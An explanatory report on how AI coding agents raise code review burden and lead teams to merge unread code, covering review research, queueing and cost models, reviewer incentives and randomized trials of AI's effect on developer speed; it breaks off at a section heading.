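# Review Burden and Unchecked Acceptance of AI-Generated Code

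## How code is reviewed and merged, and what AI tools changed

Code review means having someone other than the author read a change to a program, usually before the change is merged into the team's shared code. It descends from the code inspections that Michael Fagan formalized in 1976, in which a group met to go through a program line by line. Inspections found defects but took a lot of time, and most teams now have one or two colleagues read the change when it suits them and leave comments in a tool.

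Since 2022, programs built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have written a growing share of code. Someone still has to decide whether that code should be merged into the shared codebase. Developers disagree, as do the researchers who study them, about whether review can keep pace as AI tools take on larger and larger changes.

### One change, from task to release

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong postage on orders to Norway. Someone reports the problem as an issue, an entry in the project's task list, and a developer takes it on. In the repository, which holds the project's files and their history, she makes a branch, a separate line of the code where her unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. She corrects the postage function there and saves her edits as a commit, a reversible set of changes with a short description. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026),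 in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, call commits the fundamental units of version control, the record-keeping that lets a team undo any step. A big job may take dozens of commits.

Next she opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code. The pull request page shows the old and new code line by line (the "diff") and lets colleagues comment. On many projects, opening a pull request also starts continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds the program and runs the project's tests on each proposed change. One test might check that the postage for a parcel to Oslo is correct. Meanwhile a colleague reads the diff and perhaps asks for changes, and the developer adds commits until the colleague approves. Someone then merges the pull request, accepting it into the shared code. Customers pay the right postage once the team puts out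 a release, a numbered package of the software with a list of what is new.

Projects differ in how much of this they enforce. Google enforces nearly all of it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) documents the company's process using interviews, a survey and the logs of nine million reviewed changes. A developer first looks over her own diff and the output of automatic code analyzers, then mails the change to a reviewer. The reviewer comments, the developer replies or edits, and eventually the reviewer marks the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Automated checks run the relevant tests before the commit goes in, and a failure blocks it unless the developer explicitly overrides the result. On GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, a project's owners choose their own rules. A developer working alone can open a pull request and merge it immediately.

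### What review was for

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft engineers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Of the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. Another 39% ranked code improvement first, meaning changes that make code more readable or consistent but not more correct. Only 8% ranked sharing knowledge first and 9% keeping the team aware of changes, but 16 of the 17 interviewees mentioned learning without being asked about it.

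Reviewers' comments did not match that ranking very well. Defects accounted for 14% of the comments and code improvement for 29%. Most of the defect comments, 65 of 78, dealt with small logic errors such as a wrong condition, and five concerned security. The comments came from 200 discussion threads at one company, and counting them is a crude way to value them, since one remark about a security hole may be worth fifty about variable names. Still, the results at Google were similar. Of 44 engineers whom Sadowski and colleagues surveyed there about a recent change, two reported that the reviewer's comments had found a bug, and all 44 called code review at Google valuable. The early employee who introduced review at Google told Sadowski that the main aim had been to force developers to write code that other developers could understand.

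Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, argues that fully automating code review looks inevitable if the sole purpose of review is to find defects, but much less so if review is also how teams share knowledge and how junior engineers learn to think like experienced ones. His argument applies even if automated reviewers are excellent at finding bugs, because a team that relies on them could still end up with nobody who knows how a particular function works.

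Bacchelli and Bird attribute human reviewers' failure to catch more deep defects to the difficulty of understanding the code. Their interviewees said the hardest part of reviewing was understanding a change and the reason for it, and the programmers they surveyed rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. About 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review. Reviewers who lacked context or did not want to spend the time looked for formatting problems and obvious bugs instead.

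Reviewers have never had much attention to give each change. The median developer at Google spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing and got through four changes. That worked because the changes were small. The median change modified 24 lines and completed review in under four hours, usually with a single reviewer. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which useful comments became rarer and delays longer as changes grew. In Google's own logs, the number of comments rose with size, up to an average of 12.5 on changes of about 1,250 lines, but that is only about one comment per hundred lines. None of this proves that size itself makes reviews worse, because large changes also tend to be harder. Google was still convinced enough to press its developers to keep changes small, which has become more difficult now that AI tools are making pull requests bigger.

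### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools into autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. For review, the important difference is when a person first sees the code.

With autocomplete, that point comes early. GitHub Copilot, which launched in June 2022 and was the first widely used tool of this kind, suggests the next stretch of code as the developer types. She sees each suggestion before it enters her file and accepts or ignores it. She may accept suggestions carelessly, but they appear a few lines at a time, and she still assembles the commit and pull request herself.

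Coding agents, which spread from early 2025, are AI systems that plan, edit and test code over many steps. When a developer supervises an agent on her own machine, using a tool such as Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Code, she describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its work. She can follow along, and she approves the edits and decides what goes into the shared code. She therefore first sees the code during the work or just after it, before any pull request exists. She decides how closely to read it, and some people have stopped reading the code altogether, a practice known as vibe coding.

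GitHub introduced an unsupervised agent on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue just as she would assign one to a colleague. The agent runs on a cloud machine, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and pushes commits to a draft pull request. GitHub notifies her when the work is done. The first person to see the code therefore sees a finished proposal. Previously, a colleague reviewed the code at this stage and could question an author who had spent hours or days with it. Now the developer who asked for the postage fix reviews it much as Bacchelli and Bird's reviewers reviewed files they did not know.

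Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that supervised and unsupervised agents are hard to separate in practice, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. The volume of agent-written code has plainly grown. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 agent pull requests (pull requests whose code a coding agent wrote mostly or wholly) from GitHub up to 22 June 2025. Codex had produced over 400,000 of them in less than two months. In an extreme case that the older workflow would not have allowed, one developer submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 without an agent in three years.

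More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 started as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so the true share is probably higher. About 87% of the agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest. A separate tracker, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), found signs of an agent in 32.5% of the public pull requests it had sampled up to late September.

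Neither figure measures the share of code that AI writes, because a pull request can contain a few lines or several thousand. Google says AI generated 75% of its new code as of April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that no one has measured the share across the industry. Google also says its engineers approve this code, though the value of that approval depends largely on what it involves.

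### Three checks that people run together

A developer who calls a change "checked" may mean that its author has read it, that a colleague has reviewed it, or that it has passed automated tests. AI tools have made it more common for one of these to happen without the others.

Developers used to read their code as they wrote it, so they had at least some idea of what was in it. When an agent writes the code, reading it becomes a separate task, which the developer can do well, do badly or skip.

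Independent review is review by someone other than the person who wrote the code or told the agent to write it. Excluding the person who instructed the agent is contentious. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that agent pull requests in their GitHub data received more independent review than human ones if the developer who invoked the agent counted as a reviewer, and less if she counted as the author. Counting her as the author seems right, because if she misunderstood the requirements when she wrote the instructions, she will probably misunderstand them again when she reads the result.

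Automated tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. A test that checks the price of sending a parcel to Oslo will pass even if the new code also writes customers' addresses to a public file. When the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misreading of the task can affect both, so incorrect code can pass.

AI reviewers, programs that use an AI model to comment on pull requests or approve them, belong on the automated side of this division, even when their comments resemble a colleague's. They are already common. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% of respondents to a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. An agent's review of its own code is not independent, though these organizations may also have people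 read the code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

A change can pass one of these checks without going through the others. The developer who assigned the postage bug to an agent might merge the change as soon as she sees that the tests passed, without anyone reading the code. She might instead read every line carefully and merge it herself, without an independent review. Or she might forward the pull request unread to a colleague, who then does the author's reading as well as the reviewer's and has nobody to ask why the code was written that way. If that colleague also approves it without reading it, the record will show an independent review even though nobody read the code.

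Some companies now deliberately skip human review for some code changes. Meta's RADAR system, as Houck describes it, puts selected low- to medium-risk changes through automated analysis and AI review, and sends riskier ones to people. Meta has merged more than 331,000 changes through the automated route. Unless the author read a change before submitting it, it may have been merged without anyone reading it.

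Unchecked acceptance means using or merging AI-written code that no person has examined. Examples include merging code solely because it passes tests and approving code that neither its author nor its reviewer has read. A developer who closely reads her agent's code but merges it without a colleague's review takes a different and usually smaller risk.

Review burden is the human time and attention needed to judge proposed changes, including waiting and rework. It is hard to measure from records, because a change that nobody examines takes up no reviewing time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore separate review load, the amount there is to review, from review depth, the attention a reviewer applies. If a team's pull requests start passing review in half the time, the changes may be easier, the tools may be better, or the reviewers may have begun to skim.

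## Why faster writing can make review the limit

Suppose coding agents double the number of pull requests a team opens, and the team hires nobody. Changes can wait longer for a reviewer, reviewers can spend less time on each, or the team can merge some that nobody has read. Simple models of waiting, output and the decision to check help explain which to expect.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Take a team that can review ten pull requests a day on average. Pull requests arrive at random moments, one reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Once the queue has settled down, the mean time from opening a pull request to the end of its review is:

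mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With eight arrivals a day, that comes to 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If an AI tool raises arrivals by 20%, to 9.6 a day, it becomes 1/(10 − 9.6), or 2.5 days. The wait has grown fivefold, although the reviewer works as fast as before and still has 4% of her time free. That leaves her little time to catch up after a run of long reviews. At ten or more arrivals a day, the queue never settles. Small additions to capacity can shorten the wait just as sharply. If the team could review 12 pull requests a day, the 9.6 arrivals would take about 0.4 days each.

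The formula leaves out the time spent repairing mistakes that reviewers miss. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) count all the human time a task uses, including these later repairs. In their model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus expected rework is less than the time the task would take by hand, regardless of how fast the AI drafts.

In the paper's main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. An AI draft takes half an hour to review, but 15% of drafts come back for repairs averaging over two hours, so the mean time per task is 0.85 hours. Waiting time depends on the spread of job times as well as the mean, and the occasional long repairs delay every task behind them. For a team that would be 50% busy working by hand, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 0.55 hours without AI and 0.71 hours with it. For a team that would be 90%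 busy, AI cuts the wait from about 5 hours to 3. AI starts to shorten the wait at about 76%.

These numbers are illustrative, and the comparison assumes a fixed number of tasks, which is doubtful for software. If faster drafting led the 90% busy team to take on 30% more tasks, the team would be more than 99% busy even with AI's help.

A stable waiting time is weak evidence that review is keeping up, because reviewers can prevent a queue by reading less carefully. A reviewer who handles ten pull requests a day might spend 30 minutes on each, or five hours in total. If 20 arrive, the reviewer can clear them in the same five hours by spending 15 minutes on each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which treats review capacity as a limit on volume multiplied by time per item, cites evidence from patent offices. When promotions cut the hours that examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted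 more patents, with lower average validity. Delays and skipped reviews can also occur together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) documents a company where changes took longer to complete while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

Tools can also increase review capacity by doing some of the reviewing. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that making a person read every line caps agents' output at human reading speed. It proposes matching the checks to the risk. A dangerous change might need independent code analysis, tests written by both people and AI, review by the code's owners and a trial release to a few users. The paper also acknowledges that one model's approval of another's work may add little independent evidence.

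### How much extra code is worth

A queue counts changes without valuing them. The weak-link model, which economists use for production in stages, asks how much finished output a team gets from extra code when the human work around it does not grow. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing, designing and coordinating. Output is then:

Y = [½X^ρ + ½H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

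The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is large, more code can make up for less human effort. As σ approaches zero, output depends only on whichever input is scarcer.

Demirer and colleagues estimated σ = 0.25 from autocomplete data, which makes ρ equal to −3. If code and human effort both start at one unit, output is also one. Doubling the code raises output to (½ × ⅛ + ½)^(−1/3), or about 1.21, a gain of 21%. With unlimited code, the first term vanishes and output reaches (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so the first doubling provides most of the gain possible from code alone. Adding 25% more human effort to the doubled code would raise output to about 1.46, more than unlimited code achieves with the original amount of effort.

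The ceiling is sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.5, unlimited code could double output, and at σ = 1 or above there is no ceiling. The equal weights are also a simplification. Demirer and colleagues give code a weight of about three quarters and model several stages, from lines of code to releases. With their values, unlimited code would raise output by 59% at the first stage after writing, 32% at the next and 20% at the one after, because each stage needs human effort that hasn't increased. They call their production function highly stylized.

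They also hold human effort fixed at every later stage, which is probably too pessimistic. If a developer spends half her day writing code and AI takes over all of it, she can move those hours to her other work. H then doubles, and the ceiling in the worked example rises from 1.26 to 2.52. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, presents a similar calculation in which researchers can shift their time. There, an eightfold increase in code corresponds to an overall gain of about 2.8 times for any σ between 0.5 and 2. That range doesn't include 0.25, so the result doesn't refute Demirer and colleagues, but it suggests that the size of the bottleneck depends heavily on whether people can shift their time to the remaining work.

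For unchecked acceptance, the more important assumption in Demirer and colleagues' model is that AI output that still needs human review is worth nothing until someone reviews it. In practice, teams can merge code that nobody has read and customers can use it the same day, so review limits output only while the team requires it.

### When checking pays

Whether to insist is partly a matter of cost. A team that wants to minimize its expected costs should check a change when:

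chance of a defect × chance of catching it × loss > cost of checking

Suppose a defect that reaches customers costs $2,000, a reviewer catches 60% of defects, and each review costs $80 in reviewer time. If 10% of an agent's changes are defective, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.60 × $2,000, or $120, so it is worth doing. If only 4% of a better agent's changes are defective, a review prevents an expected loss of $48, which is less than the review costs.

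With the old agent, reviewers miss 40% of the defects, so the expected loss per change is 0.10 × 0.40 × $2,000, or $80. With the new agent, nobody reviews the changes, and the expected loss is 0.04 × $2,000, also $80. Customers are no safer per change, even though the new agent is much better. If the team now merges 300 changes a month instead of 100, its expected monthly loss from defects rises from $8,000 to $24,000.

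Skipping review can still be rational for the team, because it saves $80 per change and the extra changes are presumably worth something. But the losses from defects can rise suddenly as agents improve. Review is worth its cost only when the chance of a defect is above about 6.7%. If an agent's defect rate falls from 7% to 6%, the team stops reviewing, and the expected loss from remaining defects rises from $56 to $120 per change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the pressure to skip review will be general, because computing power lowers the cost of automating a task while scarce expertise and slow feedback raise the cost of verifying it.

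Larger changes can also favour skipping review. If a change is so long that the reviewer's catch rate falls to 30%, a review prevents only $60 of loss even at a 10% defect chance, which is less than the $80 it costs. A long queue can have the same effect. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a rule of the same form in which the cost of checking includes the delay to everything else in line. If congestion raised the cost in the example from $80 to $160, the team would check only changes with a defect chance above 13%. In one of their illustrations, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common, so reviewers let more drafts through unchecked when there are more defects to catch.

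The rule assumes that the team knows its defect rate and that finding defects is the only benefit of reading code, so it leaves out the learning that many of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees mentioned. The example also treats all changes as equally risky, which makes skipping review look more attractive than it often is. Suppose the new agent's average defect rate is 4% because a tenth of its changes have a 31% chance of a defect and the rest have a 1% chance. Reviewing only the risky tenth would cost $800 per 100 changes and cut the expected loss from $8,000 to $4,280. That works only if the team can tell in advance which changes are risky.

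### When someone else bears the loss

The examples so far assume that the person who decides whether to check a change also pays for its defects. Usually she pays only part of that cost, or none. In the earlier example of an agent with a 10% defect chance, the developer might bear $500 of the $2,000 loss, perhaps as an evening of repairs, while her employer and its customers bear the rest. A check costs her $80 but reduces her expected loss by only $30, so she skips it. This raises the expected total cost per change from $160, including $80 for the check, to $200. Her own expected cost falls by $50, while the expected cost to her employer and its customers rises by $90.

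*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this problem more fully. In the model, a worker can do a task herself, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Her employer cares more about failures than she does. A small difference in skill can abruptly change which option she chooses. A more capable AI can then lower the quality of the work an employer gets, because workers who are poor at checking stop doing the task themselves. Better checking ability can also lower quality if it is enough to make a worker delegate but not enough to make her a good checker. All of this can happen without any bias or false belief on the worker's part. The change in her choice is abrupt partly because of how the model is set up. It becomes gradual when the model includes a penalty that rises steeply with the amount of delegation.

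Paying people for good results gets more expensive as AI errors become rarer, because a checker affects the outcome only when the AI has made a mistake. In the example, a bonus for defect-free changes would have to be at least $1,333 to justify an $80 check at a 10% defect chance, and $13,333 at 1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people's effort above zero grows without bound as AI errors become rarer. It builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, says a company might rationally prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since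 people then know where to look.

Huang and colleagues find that workers do checks in more cases when they are rewarded for checking rather than for the result. This finding holds only if the employer can see the checking, but an approval on GitHub doesn't show that anyone read the code.

The person who skips the check and the person who then has to do it may work for different organizations. A volunteer who sends an open-source project a pull request she hasn't read saves the $80, and a maintainer has to spend it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners who had reviewed code and encountered AI-written pull requests, treats this as a problem of fairness and project rules as well as efficiency. Better incentives inside a company would not help that maintainer, who can only limit what she accepts or choose which submissions to review.

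### A causal theory from 3,100 documents

The models above take a reviewer's skill as given. Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how the forces on reviewers affect one another over time. They used theory because their GitHub data could support opposite conclusions, as it did about independent review.

The researchers collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to filter them for relevance, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three language models then labelled the ideas in each document and attached a quotation to every label. To avoid building in one view of AI, the researchers gave one labelling model a neutral outlook, one a critical outlook and one an appreciative outlook. The researchers turned the resulting 4,838 labels into a causal diagram themselves, after an attempt to automate that step produced 15,029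 mostly shallow and repetitive statements.

The diagram has 26 constructs, such as review load, review depth and code quality, and 67 relationships between them. The researchers give a direction for 64 of the relationships, for instance that a heavier load reduces depth. They leave three contested, namely the effects of automated review on quality and on security, and the effect of review rules on waiting time.

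The theory includes feedback loops. In one, reviewers skim when load rises, so they learn less about the code, and the team builds up "comprehension debt", a gap between what its software does and what anyone there understands. That makes the next review harder, and with the same load still arriving, reviewers have more reason to skim. In another, developers who spend their days reviewing write less code, lose some of their coding skill and so become worse reviewers. Long hours of reviewing also wear down their motivation. In the queue example, with 9.6 arrivals a day, a slight loss of skill that cut capacity from 10 reviews a day to 9.7 would lengthen the mean time from 2.5 days to 10.

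The loops can also improve review. A sceptical reviewer reads more closely, catches more and learns more, which makes her better at the next review. Scepticism matters especially for AI-written code because its polish, by many practitioners' accounts, makes reviewers less wary.

From this, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the expertise of a team's reviewers and the way the team organizes review determine whether software gets better or worse, not AI. In their clearest example, a rule that sends only risky changes to a person can shorten waits, while one that sends every change to a person lengthens them. The worked example with the risky tenth of changes is consistent with this conclusion.

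That conclusion is right if it means that practice matters, but it is easy to take too far. They say the outcome depends partly on the quality of automated reviewers, which most teams buy from someone else. An open-source project also doesn't control how many strangers send it code. The theory doesn't include effect sizes, so it can't show whether good practice would offset a tripling of volume. And a claim that the effect could go either way, depending on the team, will fit almost any result unless researchers specify beforehand which practices should produce which outcome. Narrower propositions, such as the one that a heavier review load makes reviews less thorough, are much easier to test.

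The theory is based on what people chose to write in public. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such writing over-represents vocal early adopters, vendors and people explaining an incident after the fact, and that AI may have written some of it. A large sample doesn't remove those biases, because many posts can repeat the same popular belief. Some of the theory's 67 relationships are true by definition, and the researchers inferred others from passages that don't state them outright. They present the theory as one for others to test, and say that another team could have drawn the diagram differently.

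## Randomized trials of how long developers take with AI

People who worry about a review bottleneck assume that AI lets developers write code faster. A developer can't easily tell whether it does, because she never does the same task under the same conditions both with and without AI. In a randomized trial, something like a coin flip decides which tasks she may use AI on. The two sets of tasks should then be about equally hard on average, so a large enough difference in time is probably due to the AI.

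METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Nearly everyone had expected AI to make them faster.

### METR's early-2025 trial

The 16 developers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway.

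The developers listed real tasks from their projects, such as bug fixes and new features, and broke up any that would take much more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to use any tool or none. Most used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, submitted pull requests as usual, made any changes that reviewers asked for, and reported how long they had actively worked on each task before and after review.

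They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation, plus an error term:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and the forecast adjusts for how hard the task looked beforehand. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed (e^β − 1 = 0.19), with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the gap is 34%, partly because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The interval accounts for chance in the times and the assignment, but not for the possibility that the 16 volunteers differ from other developers.

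Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% cut and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, combines the developers' forecast with the measured result. A developer who expected AI to reduce a 100-minute task to 76 minutes would have needed 119 minutes, over 50% longer than planned.

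The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times, at about 0.6 with or without AI, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. They could tell where AI was more useful but were wrong about how useful it was overall. Some may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. One developer told METR that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. Others noticed no difference in effort, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

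### Where the time went

METR also had people watch 143 hours of the screen recordings and label what each developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and the screen was idle more often. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

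Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI generated for them. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code himself. Every developer reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the exit survey, 75% said they typically read every line of the AI-written code they used. The other options were to skim it or to check only that its output was correct.

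Reading and repairing AI code doesn't account for the whole slowdown. If a task took 119 minutes with AI and 100 without, the 9% of time spent on that work would be about 11 minutes. A developer who skipped it with no ill effects would still have needed 108 minutes. The 9% probably undercounts checking, because the labels have separate categories for running tests and trying out the program. The labellers also started with the shorter recordings, and larger changes may need proportionally more reading.

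### Why AI might have slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine.

Familiarity is among the more convincing of the five explanations. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best and on tasks they could do without documentation. An expert who already knows which three lines to change gains little from a tool that has to search for them. But a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time thought AI had saved him three hours.

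The size of the projects and the unwritten knowledge they required probably contributed to the slowdown too. Developers described AI making edits in the wrong place, or failing to account for an odd-looking line that had to stay for compatibility with older versions. This explanation comes from interviews, not from a comparison of large and small projects. The AI's unreliability is easier to document, since developers threw away more than half of what it generated. The fifth explanation, excessive optimism, can account for why developers kept using AI when they were free to stop, but not for why it slowed them down.

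Inexperience with the tools doesn't clearly explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience did work faster with AI, which may reflect practice or may just mean he was unusual.

The slowdown may also have come from developers doing more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast time, although a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and extra lines may add nothing useful. Developers who thought their AI tasks had grown were slowed down less. Errors in self-reported time are a less likely explanation, because screen recordings showed a 25% slowdown on tasks where the developers' own reports showed 24%.

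Becker and colleagues warn that these comparisons split an already small sample. The overall slowdown held up under different ways of measuring and estimating it, so it was probably real for these developers and projects with the tools of early 2025. The researchers say the result doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, and that later tools might speed up even this group.

### The follow-up and the tasks it missed

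METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had already moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on completion time in either group.

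METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and such a trial requires them to do so on half of their tasks.

A randomized trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it would speed up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI would cut five of them to 90 minutes and the other five to 40, saving her 35% of her time overall. Any task she submits has an even chance of being assigned to be done without AI, so she withholds three of those on which AI would save her an hour. The trial now shows a saving of about 24%. If she withholds all five, it shows 10%. That is correct for the tasks she submits, since they are still randomly assigned, but too low for her work as a whole. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had withheld some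 tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

Refusing to take part has the same effect on a larger scale. If the developers who gain most from AI stay away, the average measured gain among those who remain is too low. METR made this worse by cutting its pay from $150 an hour to $50, since a developer who dislikes working without AI might accept it for the higher rate but not the lower one. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, even for the ten people who took part in both, because they may have chosen their tasks differently the second time.

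Some developers also didn't finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, which biases the comparison even among submitted tasks. If a developer must do a one-hour task and a five-hour task without AI and gives up on the long one, the average time without AI falls from three hours to one. Adjusting for developers' forecasts helps if they expected the task to be long, but not if it turned out to be harder than they expected.

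Agents that work in parallel also make "time spent" hard to define. A developer might write instructions for 10 minutes, work on something else for an hour while the agent runs, and then check the result for 20 minutes. If she reports 90 minutes, the agent looks slow even though she got another hour of work done. If she reports 30, she may leave out the time it took to get back into the task. Her report could overstate or understate the time, and METR considered this problem less serious than the missing tasks and people.

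The effect of this selection is hard to estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the public data, found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The one-hour threshold is open to question, because TFD chose it partly for producing a larger difference. The results support METR's view that AI helps more on the missing tasks, but they also suggest that developers still expected too much from AI, as they had in the first trial. TFD reached a saving of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and choosing values that favoured AI. TFD presents this as a rough exercise, and no calculation of this kind can recover what happened on tasks that nobody submitted.

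METR believes that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. It has since tried cheaper methods, including an analysis of transcripts from seven of its technical staff. In that analysis, it estimated that tasks done with Claude Code would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. METR treats those figures as a soft upper bound because people use agents for tasks that suit them, including some they wouldn't otherwise have done.

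METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives several reasons to doubt these answers. One is that in its first trial, the speedup developers believed they had differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who know that result well, gave lower estimates of the gain in value than any other group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so people with strong views about AI may also be overrepresented.

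METR does not appear to have published another randomized trial since. It expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because it will have to pay people for more extra hours when they work without AI.

### Earlier trials at companies

The company trials came before METR's, used much less capable tools, and mostly found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which then offered only autocomplete. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%).

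That estimate applies to developers who used Copilot, and many with access didn't. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers with access signed up. Cui and colleagues therefore divided the difference in output by the difference in use. If Copilot use was 40 percentage points higher in the invited group and that group completed 10% more pull requests, the implied gain for each user would be 25%. This works only if the invitation affected output solely by getting people to use Copilot.

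The data were noisy, partly because developers completed no pull requests in most weeks, and the results varied between the companies. Less experienced developers took up Copilot more often and gained more from it. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also employed two of the six researchers. Microsoft's experiment ended early because developers in the comparison group heard about AI coding tools and wanted access, a milder form of the problem METR had three years later.

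In Google's trial in the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues randomly assigned 96 of the company's engineers to work with or without three AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and made edits from written instructions (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). All the engineers had the same task, which was to add a logging service to ten files of code they hadn't seen before. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without.

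Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the time developers took by about 21%, after adjusting for differences such as seniority and hours spent coding each day. The 95% interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so it includes zero, although a simpler test without the adjustments was statistically significant. The researchers were evaluating their own company's tools, which they acknowledge could have biased the results.

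| Trial | AI tools | Work | What the researchers counted | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | Copilot autocomplete | Ordinary work at three companies | Completed pull requests per week | 26% more |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Google's completion and editing features | One set task in unfamiliar code | Time on the task | 21% less time |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Mostly Cursor, including its agent mode | Developers' own tasks in projects they knew well | Developer's active time, including changes after review | 19% more time |
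| METR, late 2025 | Newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex | Developers' own tasks in a wider range of projects | Developer's active time | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) |

### Why the results differ

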